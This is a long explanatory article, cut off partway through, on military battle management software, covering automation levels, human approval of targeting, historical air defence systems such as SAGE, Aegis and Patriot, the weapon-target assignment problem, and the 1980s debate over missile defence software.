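# Battle management systems: automated decision support in war and its risks

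## What a battle management system does

A battle management system is software that combines information about a battle and helps assign forces, weapons and supplies to tasks. These systems vary widely in scale. A squad leader may mark an enemy position on a terminal's map and send the coordinates to an artillery battery without anyone reading them out over the radio. A headquarters running a whole theatre of war may use a system to track thousands of aircraft, ships, vehicles and depots. France's army has its own system, SICS, and about a dozen countries, including the United States, Germany and Britain, use the Danish-made SitaWare.

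The software serves command and control, meaning the authority, people and procedures by which a commander directs forces. Commanders did this work with paper maps and runners long before they had computers. Much of the software's output is now decision support, which is information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, decision support systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate, hand-crafted decision trees. Developers now tend to train the software on data instead, and the term "AI decision support" covers systems that use machine learning in this way. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and see why it produced a given answer, but mostly has to test a trained model and count how often its answers are right.

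### One report, from detection to assessment

A hypothetical example shows the working cycle of a battle management system. A brigade holds one bank of a river. At 3:10 a.m., a drone's infrared camera detects something warm beside a barn on the other side.

The camera's report contains a position, a time and a heat reading. The system compares these with its existing records, finds no match, and opens a track, which is a running record of one detected object's position, motion and supposed identity. Two minutes later, a ground radar detects something moving 300 metres from the barn. The software must determine whether the warm object has driven off or whether there are two objects. If it merges two objects into one track, or splits one object into two tracks, every later step will rely on incorrect tracks.

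The next step is identification. An image-recognition program compares the drone's pictures with examples it learned from and returns "rocket launcher, 87 per cent". The analyst can accept the label, change it, or send the drone back for another look. Here the analyst accepts it, and a red symbol appears on the common operational picture, the single shared display of where friendly forces, enemy forces and other relevant objects are. The brigade staff, the artillery and the neighbouring unit all see the same symbol, which here does not show the 87 per cent or that the label came from a single camera.

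A staff officer now makes a target nomination, which proposes the launcher for attack. The software checks the coordinates against the no-strike list, which records protected places such as schools and hospitals, and finds no entry for the barn. It also identifies the weapons that could reach the target: a howitzer battery 12 kilometres away, a rocket unit farther back, and an armed drone that has to land in 20 minutes. Choosing a weapon is easy with one target, but with forty targets and too few shells it becomes the weapon-target assignment problem, the mathematical problem of dividing a limited stock of weapons among targets. Here the system ranks three courses of action, each a candidate plan stating which forces do what, when and with which weapons, and places the plan that uses the howitzers first.

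A major reads the proposal and approves it. The system writes a fire order in the right format and sends it to the battery's computer, and the battery fires. The drone flies over again. An analyst compares the pictures from before and after and records whether the shells destroyed, damaged or missed the launcher. That assessment enters the system as a new report, and the cycle starts again.

The major approves the strike late in the process and relies on the results of every earlier step. Suppose a clinic moved into the barn last month and nobody added it to the no-strike list. The check against the list still finds no conflict, and the major's screen looks the same as it would for a launcher beside an empty barn.

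John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The argument for speed in battle management systems comes from this idea, because the side that completes the cycle faster acts on current information while its opponent is still reacting to old information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the presumption today is that AI will make this cycle both faster and better, which are separate claims.

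### The six functions of AI decision support

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They found no single clear definition of AI decision support in the literature, so they define it by six functions, all of which a system must perform to qualify. Some of their examples come from the Maven Smart System, the US military's shared targeting platform.

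| Function | What the software does | A military example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and connects them in one knowledge base | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply data and social media posts feed the same store |
| Generate | Produces information that fits one user's job | An air defender sees the aircraft that might pose a threat, with the friendly units able to intercept them |
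| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A staff rearranges its steps so that several run in parallel |
| Automate | Carries out the routine steps that follow a decision | Once a person approves, Maven passes the target data and fire orders to artillery units |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, in whole or in part | The software filters a report by classification before an ally receives it |
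| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Maven reads the status of artillery units from the Army's fire-control software and sends orders back through it |

In the artillery example, software generates a proposal, a person approves it, and software then sends the order. The system has no function named "decide". Nobody retypes anything between these steps, which removes a slow, error-prone task but also some chances for a clerk copying out coordinates to notice that they look odd.

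Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also explain why such systems tend to grow. Richer data supports better tools, which make the data easier to query, and users then want to add more sources.

### Degrees of automation

"Automated" is too coarse a word for the major's situation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, and from their work comes the best-known scale of automation. In the form that later writers usually quote, it has ten levels:

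1. The person does everything, and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
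10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A system with a "human in the loop" is at level 5 on this scale, because it acts only after a person approves. A system with a "human on the loop" is at level 6, because it acts unless a person stops it. If the major does not respond because they are asleep, on another call or unsure, a level 5 system holds fire, while a level 6 system shoots.

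Some writers add a further category, "out of the loop", for weapons that find and attack targets with no one involved after launch. Real weapons do not always fit these categories. *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021), a post on the blog of the law journal WJLTA, gives the example of Israel's Harpy. Users commonly launch it with specific objectives already programmed in, but it can then circle for up to two and a half hours, and its choice of target becomes less certain during that time.

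A deeper problem with a single ladder is that it treats the whole job as one task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the brigade's case, gathering is almost wholly automatic, and analysis is nearly so, with one analyst checking labels. Deciding is at level 5. Acting is mixed, because software transmits the order and a crew loads the gun.

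Ukraine is a real example of the same unevenness. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the country's battle management software, Delta. It combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and electronic warfare sensors with reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Yet a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. By contrast, the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis can be highly automated in all four stages at once. Since the 1980s, they have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on.

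So any description of how automated a system is needs to name the stage, and automating one stage can affect the others. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. They wanted designers to judge it mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Someone who has only watched for hours may be slow to take over when the machine fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) sets out the case for the middle levels, which is that an operator who keeps part of the job also stays aware of the situation.

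### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The brigade's system recommends an attack, while an autonomous weapon can carry one out on its own. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes the two by target selection, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

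In a semi-autonomous system, software may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the selection. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems does not require a person to approve every shot. The phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from before the 2023 revision.

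The distinction therefore depends on what the operator does when selecting a target. If a major receives 80 nominations in an eight-hour shift, that leaves six minutes for each, enough to open the drone video and perhaps ring the analyst. With a faster system that delivers 800, the major has 36 seconds for each. Most of the nominations have been right so far, and the battery is waiting. If the major starts to approve everything, the procedure is still level 5 on paper, but the guns hit the same targets that they would hit at level 7. In practice the image-recognition program is now selecting the targets, although nobody has changed the weapon or its legal category. How often this happens in real headquarters is an empirical question.

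Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the choice of what to strike is moving into the program that directs it. Their definition would include any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this still excludes the brigade's system, because the major has to press a button. But they also say that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader and would include the brigade's system and arguably its map display. Neither wording specifies how much attention the major must give a target before pressing the button.

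A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a yearly review of key guidance after that. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them, though he too sees no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

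### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following bad advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Suppose the warm object by the barn is a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes, and the program labels it a rocket launcher. The pipes are visible in the video on the next screen, but the major reads the label and approves without looking.

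Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or the machine is known to be more reliable. After the incident with the pipes, the major stops trusting the program and judges every picture by eye. According to the brigade's records, the program gets 95 labels in 100 right and officers get 85. The major's distrust is understandable, but it makes the results worse. Overruling the program is not always aversion. A major who knows about the clinic in the barn has information the program lacks and ought to overrule it.

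Wood and colleagues list automation bias among the common objections to decision support, along with action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be wiser. They add that the framing of a choice can sway the person making it. For example, a screen that offers three ways to attack a barn but no option to keep watching steers the operator towards attacking.

A little arithmetic shows what human approval can and cannot do. Say a system nominates N targets and a share e of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects a share c of the wrong ones and a share r of the right ones. Then

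wrong attacks approved = N × e × (1 − c)

valid targets lost = N × (1 − e) × r

If a system nominates 100 targets and 10 are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors and rejects 10 per cent of the valid targets allows 2 wrong attacks and loses 9 valid targets. A reviewer who approves everything allows all 10 wrong attacks. One who distrusts the machine and rejects half of its nominations regardless of merit allows 5 and loses 45 valid targets. Automation bias lowers the share of errors caught (c), and algorithm aversion raises the share of valid targets rejected (r).

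The careful reviewer rejected 17 nominations in all. Someone who rejected 17 at random would have the same rejection rate but let through about 8 wrong attacks instead of 2. A headquarters therefore cannot use its rejection rate to show that its approval process works. It has to find out afterwards which nominations were wrong, including those its officers approved.

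## Air defence computers and weapon assignment, 1950s to 1980s

Armed forces automated air defence decades before most other kinds of battle, mainly because defenders have so little time. If radar detects a jet bomber 200 miles away flying at 600 miles an hour, they have 20 minutes to identify it, choose a weapon and get a fighter in front of it. A ship has far less time against a low-flying missile. A missile five metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a radar 15 metres up until it is about 25 kilometres away, and at 300 metres a second it arrives about 84 seconds later. A crew with telephones and a plotting table might cope with one slow bomber, but not with fifty at once.

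Air defence also suited the computers of the time. A radar echo is easy to turn into numbers, and an aircraft stands out against a nearly empty sky and cannot stop and take cover. Two or three echoes are enough to predict roughly where it will be in a minute. A 1950s computer could do that arithmetic, but it could not usefully analyse a photograph of a river bank. Identification remained a weak point of these systems because an echo does not show whose aircraft it is.

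### SAGE

In the early 1950s the United States still relied partly on volunteers with binoculars to spot Soviet bombers. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a lecture by two veterans of the SAGE air defence project and a historian, describes the Ground Observer Corps, which at its peak had 305,000 volunteers at 8,000 posts. The volunteers telephoned air bases about airliners and birds that they mistook for bombers. Checking a report took so long that a real bomber would already have arrived, so commanders ignored the reports.

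According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, an official Air Force history, critics of the radar network that the United States was building at the end of 1950 expected it to stop, at best, 5 to 30 per cent of the bombers in a raid. A group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 estimated that existing and planned defences would stop at most 20 per cent. They thought that early warning radars across Canada, automatic communications and better weapons could raise this to 60 or 70 per cent.

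General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought money for bombers would do more good. He told Congress in March 1953 that a defence able to stop 25 per cent of attackers was already highly capable, since the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. That comparison is weak for nuclear war, in which half a dozen bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. The same objection applies to the scientists' case, because a defence that stops 70 out of 100 bombers still lets 30 through. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran Air Defense Command, thought the automated system was too far off, so he preferred a version of a cheaper rival based on a British system that gave controllers better electronic displays. McMullen suggests that news of a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 ended the opposition to automation within the administration.

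The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. *Sage*, a late-1950s paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes a plan for about thirty direction centres, each responsible for one sector of airspace. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the design, gives the final number as 24, with 3 combat centres above them, and dates full operation to 1963. Each direction centre had a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and an identical one on standby. The active computer copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so switching over took seconds and lost little data.

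An interception started with the radar sites, which sent digital data to the direction centre over telephone lines. The computer converted the reports to one set of coordinates and stored a position and velocity for each aircraft. Operators saw their part of the map on 19-inch screens, which the computer updated every two and a half seconds. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that they could use a light gun to request information about an aircraft or assign it an identification number. When an operator pointed the gun at a symbol and pulled the trigger, a light sensor in the gun detected the flash as the screen drew that symbol, and the computer identified the symbol from the timing.

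Flight plans for expected friendly traffic arrived by teletype. If a track did not match them, officers in the identification section judged whether it was hostile. A weapons director then chose fighters or missiles and handed the track to an intercept director, who supervised the attack while the computer calculated the course.

The geometry is simple if both aircraft fly straight and level. Let r be the bomber's position relative to the fighter, v the bomber's velocity and s the fighter's speed. They meet after the time t at which

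|r + v × t| = s × t

Suppose a bomber is 120 miles due north of a fighter and flying east at 8 miles a minute, and the fighter flies at 10 miles a minute. After 20 minutes the bomber is 160 miles farther east and 200 miles from where the fighter started, which is the distance the fighter can fly in that time. The fighter should therefore head about 53 degrees east of north, well ahead of the bomber's current position. If the bomber turns, the required heading changes, so the computer had to keep repeating the calculation with new radar data. Earnest recalled that early versions of the guidance program ignored the fighter's turning radius. A later version allowed for it, which helped when the fighter had to get into position for an attack from the side.

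At first, controllers read the headings to pilots over voice radio. Later, a data link sent the headings straight to a cockpit display, and the computer could also steer missiles.

Of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues later defined, SAGE automated most of the information gathering, much of the analysis and a good part of the action, and left the decision to people. Everett and colleagues thought people were better than the computer at recognising some patterns and were needed for tactical judgements, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. More than a hundred people in each centre made those judgements, but they worked from pictures that the program had filtered. The program could also push urgent displays onto their screens, reject an operator's action and show the reason.

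SAGE could not launch a weapon by itself. The weapons director had to designate the target, and the intercept director had to launch the weapon. The historian Paul Edwards said, however, that the designers had considered automatic launch. Earnest led a team that had to prove that no single person could fire a nuclear-armed Bomarc missile.

Two faults bypassed these safeguards. Bomarc sites had a test mode, in which crews sent simulated firing commands to check the electronics. An engineer found that if a crew switched from "test" to "operate" without first resetting each missile, every missile that had received a test command would rise and fire. Boeing fixed this quickly. The other fault was in the telephone lines from the computer to the launch site. If the main line failed, a box at the far end switched to the backup, but if the backup had failed too, the box amplified the noise and turned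 it into random bits. The team calculated that these would form a firing command in a little over two minutes. A launch also needed a direction, speed and altitude within a time limit, so a missile would most likely rise into position and then abort. Two weeks after the team reported this, it happened in a suburb of Washington. The approval procedure worked as designed but could not prevent this, because the false command arose after the point where people gave approval.

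Jamming was a bigger weakness. In his first week on the project, Earnest asked a radar specialist what SAGE would do if the enemy jammed its radars. "Well, we shut down," he replied. Earnest concluded that the system "worked fine in peacetime". He was a disillusioned engineer speaking some 40 years later, but Edwards also said that SAGE was easy to jam and that people had fudged many of its tests. SAGE never faced a real bomber raid. By 1963 the main threat had shifted to ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop, though parts of it ran until 1983. Edwards described the 1983 plan for missile defence in space as a repeat of SAGE.

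### The Naval Tactical Data System

A fleet had an extra problem because its radars and weapons were on moving ships. In each ship's combat information centre, sailors plotted radar contacts by hand and reported the important ones to other ships by voice. Each ship therefore had its own map, and two ships might fire at the same aircraft while a second aircraft flew past them both.

The US Navy developed the Naval Tactical Data System in the 1950s and began to deploy it in the early 1960s. A computer on each equipped ship kept a file of tracks and exchanged them with the other ships over a radio data link called Link 11. A station could not send and receive at the same time, so the ships took turns. The link divided messages into blocks of 30 bits, with 24 for data and 6 for detecting and correcting errors. It could use high frequencies, which reached ships beyond the horizon, or ultra-high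 frequencies, which needed smaller antennas but had a shorter range.

A ship measures an aircraft's position relative to itself, so an error in the ship's own position shifts every track it reports to other ships. If one ship's navigation is off by two miles, an aircraft that two ships both see can appear on the shared map as two aircraft two miles apart. Before sharing tracks, crews therefore have to align the ships' coordinates, a procedure the Navy calls gridlock. The software or an operator then has to judge whether two nearby reports come from one aircraft. If they do, the ships give it a single track number, and normally only the ship with the best data keeps reporting it.

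With a common track file, an air defence commander could assign each aircraft to one ship. The software could also rank threats and propose weapons, while officers gave the orders. But if an operator on one ship labelled a friendly aircraft hostile, the label could appear on every screen in the group. An officer on another ship might mistake the copied label for independent confirmation.

### Aegis and Patriot

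The US Navy first put Aegis into service in 1983, on the cruiser Ticonderoga, and the US Army fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s. Both linked the air picture to the weapons much more closely than earlier systems had. Their radars are phased arrays, flat panels with thousands of small elements. The computer adjusts the timing of the signal at each element to point the beam in a new direction almost instantly, without moving the panel. This lets one radar search the sky, follow a hundred or so tracks and communicate with missiles in flight, a combination of tasks that no operator could schedule by hand.

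Aegis also increased the number of targets one ship could engage at once. With older missiles, a guidance radar had to stay on one target for the whole flight, so a ship with two such radars could attack only two aircraft at a time. An Aegis missile navigates itself for most of the flight, with occasional corrections, and only near the end does it need a separate radar to illuminate the target. The Ticonderoga had four of these illuminators, which the software could share among more than four missiles by staggering their arrivals, provided it got the timing right.

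An Aegis crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. The names and details vary between software versions, but the range is roughly this:

| Mode | What the software does | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Tracks aircraft and calculates whether a weapon can reach them | Selects each target and orders the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Prepares part of the engagement for certain kinds of threat | Completes the engagement and orders the shot |
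| Automatic up to launch | Carries out nearly all the steps | Gives the final consent to fire |
| Fully automatic ("Auto-Special") | Fires at any track that meets the preset rules | Watches, and can stop it |

The third mode is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with a human in the loop, and the fourth is about level 6, with a human on the loop. Aegis crews also have a physical firing key, and no missile leaves the ship unless someone turns it.

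Officers write the preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, before the fight. Each rule has the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this". A hypothetical statement might order an engagement if a track is not marked friendly, is within 20 miles, flies below 1,000 feet at more than 500 knots, and is heading for the ship. This would exclude an airliner at 30,000 feet. The officer has time to consult a map and a list of air routes, and can judge much better than during an 84-second attack. But the officer is judging a class of tracks that do not exist yet. When a track arrives, the software compares its recorded height, speed and identity with the rule. If the recorded height is wrong, the software can apply the rule to an aircraft the officer meant to exclude.

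Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and recommends engagements, and an operator in a truck-mounted control station presses a button to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator intervenes. Crews usually have time to use semi-automatic mode against aircraft. The argument for automatic mode is that ballistic missiles may leave about a minute between detection and impact.

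A separate order, the weapons control status, sets what a crew may shoot at. Under "weapons free" the crew may fire at anything not identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at something identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The Patriot operator can put a track on hold so that the software does not engage it. A "cease fire" order stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue. A "hold fire" order also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if possible. These controls only help if someone notices the mistake in time. If the software has a firm track after 15 seconds and must launch by 40 seconds, the operator has 25 seconds to find a reason to object, probably using the same screen that shows the wrong label.

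### The weapon-target assignment problem

When several threats arrive together, the defenders also have to divide their interceptors among them. The usual mathematical form, here as Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give it, is

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The symbols mean the following:

- i numbers the weapons, from 1 to M, and j numbers the targets, from 1 to N.
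- Vⱼ is the value of target j. In air defence it can stand for the damage that threat j will do if it gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon i goes to target j, and 0 if not.
- Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapons", and Σⱼ means "add up over all targets".

Each weapon goes to exactly one target, so the values of xᵢⱼ for each weapon i add up to 1. A weapon that does not fire at target j contributes a factor of 1, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. The product is therefore the probability that target j survives everything fired at it, and the whole sum is the expected damage.

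Multiplying the interceptors' miss probabilities assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently. If two interceptors each hit with probability 0.8, the target then has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving. But if the two always miss together, because the same jamming affects both, the chance is 0.2, the same as with one interceptor.

The product also makes the problem hard. The benefit of assigning a weapon to a target depends on which other weapons are assigned to it, so nobody can score each pairing separately and add up the scores. With M weapons and N targets there are N^M possible plans. For 20 of each that is about 10^26, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need over three billion years to check them all. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem.

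In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) note that the problem is easy to solve when all weapons are identical or when each target can receive at most one weapon. For the general problem, they wrote that no existing exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. A warship of the 1980s with a mixed set of weapons therefore had to rely on heuristics, which are fast rules that usually find a good plan but do not guarantee the best one.

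The simplest heuristic, a greedy one, assigns the weapon to the target where it most reduces expected damage, fixes that pairing, and repeats until no weapons are left. A local search starts from a complete plan and tries to improve it, for instance by moving one weapon to another target or having several weapons exchange targets in a cycle. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) mentions genetic algorithms among the methods for larger problems. These keep a population of plans and combine parts of the good ones.

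Ahuja and colleagues built an exact method and a local search. The exact method took about 16 hours on a problem with 80 weapons and 80 targets. The local search found plans at or very near the optimum for 200 weapons and 400 targets in under three seconds.

Exact methods have since become fast enough for large problems. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report solving in seconds problems that used to take hours, and handling 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Their method treats each possible group of weapons for a target as one option with a known result. The problem then becomes choosing among options whose results add up. There are far too many options to list, so the program starts with a few and generates another only when it could improve the plan. Pytlak and colleagues used a version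 of this method to solve a case with 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Such speeds are possible even though the problem is NP-complete, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and many practical ones are easier.

These results measure how fast a program can find the best plan for a given table of values and probabilities, not whether such tables are accurate in battle. Ahuja and colleagues drew their hit probabilities at random between 0.60 and 0.90 because the real figures are classified.

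### Two interceptors, two threats

Take two threats, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 6, and two interceptors with these hit probabilities:

| | Against A | Against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Interceptor 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The greedy method starts with whichever of the four possible shots removes the most expected damage. This is interceptor 1 against A, which removes 10 × 0.8 = 8 units and leaves 2 units of expected damage from A. Interceptor 2 would then remove 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 units from A or 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 from B, so the method assigns it to A as well.

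There are only four plans, so it is easy to check them all:

| Plan | Expected damage from A | Expected damage from B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at A (greedy) | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 1 at A, 2 at B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 at B, 2 at A | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Both at B | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.44 | 11.44 |

The best plan assigns interceptor 1 to B and interceptor 2 to A, which leaves 4.8. The greedy method misses this plan because it assigns interceptor 1 to A, although only interceptor 1 has a good chance against B. A local search would fix the greedy plan in one step by moving interceptor 1 from A to B.

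Time to look between shots would help even more. Suppose the crew fires interceptor 2 at A and waits for the result. If it hits, which happens 70 per cent of the time, interceptor 1 goes to B and leaves 1.8. If it misses, interceptor 1 goes to A and leaves 8, with 2 from A and 6 from B. The average is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.66. Planning such sequences exactly is much harder, because the number of combinations of surviving targets doubles with each target added. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning ahead, carrying out only the first round, then solving the problem again with the targets that remain.

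Suppose that B is an airliner misidentified as an attacker. The computer's inputs are unchanged, so the optimiser still sends interceptor 1 at B and reports an expected damage of 4.8. In reality, this plan has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the airliner and leaves an expected damage of 3 from A. If B had been identified correctly, both interceptors would have gone to A, leaving an expected damage of 0.6. The greedy method, though the worse algorithm, happens to choose that plan and spares the airliner by luck. An officer could find the error only by checking B's identity, because the optimiser's arithmetic is correct. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter.

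A designer can build some of this doubt into the formula. Let q be the probability that B is hostile and L the harm of shooting down an airliner, on the same scale as the other values. The value of B then becomes 6 × q − L × (1 − q). An optimiser that receives only the label "hostile" uses 6, which is equivalent to setting q to 1. Moving interceptor 1 from A to B is worthwhile only if the value of B exceeds about 3.4, so if L is 100, q has to be above 0.975.

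## The 1980s dispute over battle management software

A designer can include a doubt such as q in a formula only after thinking of it. In 1983 the United States began two programmes whose software would have to cope with situations nobody had thought of. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, started Strategic Computing, partly to develop artificial intelligence that would advise commanders and pilots. President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Such a defence would leave people almost no time to make decisions. Computer scientists then argued in public about whether anyone could trust such software before a war had tested it.

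### Strategic Computing's battle management projects

DARPA's main example of the problem was a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. According to *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, the radar tracked aircraft automatically, and the enemy owned the same model. Enemy pilots approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but the troops in the field had no way to program it. Engineers had to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days.

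The proposed remedy was the expert system, a program that stores an expert's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". DARPA expected people to be able to change the rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics. It also expected the system to explain its reasoning, which conventional programs of the time could not do.

DARPA planned a system for a carrier battle group that would display the whole battle area and list what the enemy might intend, ranked by likelihood. It would then generate courses of action, run a fast simulation of each, and explain which looked best. Once the commander chose one, the software would write and send out the operation plan, compare events with the simulation, warn when the staff needed to replan, and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion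 instructions a second. At the time, expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules, and the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

DARPA mentioned land combat in the plan only as a possible alternative or extension. It later split the work into three projects: one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, one for a ship, and one for land forces (AirLand Battle Management). The Good Science Project's favourable history of the programme, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, reports results only from the two naval projects.

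At the fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test bed in a nearby room. It received the same data as the headquarters, but they isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried the software and told the developers what to change. The first of five expert systems arrived in June 1986 and soon helped the staff monitor ships in the Pacific. By 1987 the software could do some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours.

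The shipboard system went on a six-month tour in 1986 while it was still a prototype that could not keep up with events in real time. Most of the developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year to try on real data.

These tools were useful but narrower than the adviser in the 1983 plan. A tenfold gain in speed does not show that the plans were any better, and the data at Pearl Harbor were collected in peacetime, when nobody was attacking the fleet. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but later withdrew funding for the book. Roland and Shiman found that even DARPA veterans disagreed about what the programme had achieved.

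Lockheed's engineers built the programme's assistant for fighter pilots by combining separate expert systems for tactics, mission planning and other jobs. Each served its own objective, and the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice, a problem that matters for any system built from several advisers. The engineers found a way to infer the pilot's goals and make the advice more coherent, but the assistant never went into service, according to the Good Science Project.

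Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that worried about military reliance on computers, had attacked the reasoning behind the plan in 1984. DARPA had argued that commanders needed more intelligent machines because war was becoming less predictable. The three replied that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not anticipate, so unpredictability was a reason to rely on them less. They thought the plan would create a false sense of security, and they opposed using AI systems for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

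The radar story partly supports the critics. Rules that troops could edit would have shortened the repair, but nobody knew a rule was missing until a crew had lost four tracks. DARPA's case is stronger for headquarters planning, where an officer may have hours to reject a bad suggestion, than for missile defence, where DARPA itself expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

### Parnas's argument against the missile defence software

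The organisation running SDI appointed a panel on battle management computing, the Eastport Study Group, which reported in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). By the panel's figures, a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to intercept them, as they fall through the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds. Software would have to detect the launches, track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check the results.

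David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, resigned from the panel in June 1985. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had not objected to defence research before, and he based his case on features of this project.

Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer loads a bridge slightly more, it bends slightly more, so a few tests can support conclusions about the loads in between. But a program can work perfectly for one input and fail completely for the next. Testing every case is impractical, because a program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10^30 combinations, which would take some 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. According to Parnas, programmers rely on trial and error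 instead. They release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough, and users report the rest.

He then listed six properties of the missile defence software, several of which rule out this way of working:

1. **Unknown targets.** The programmers have to assume how enemy missiles and decoys look and move, for instance when they decide what to filter out as noise. The enemy can change some of this on the day of battle.
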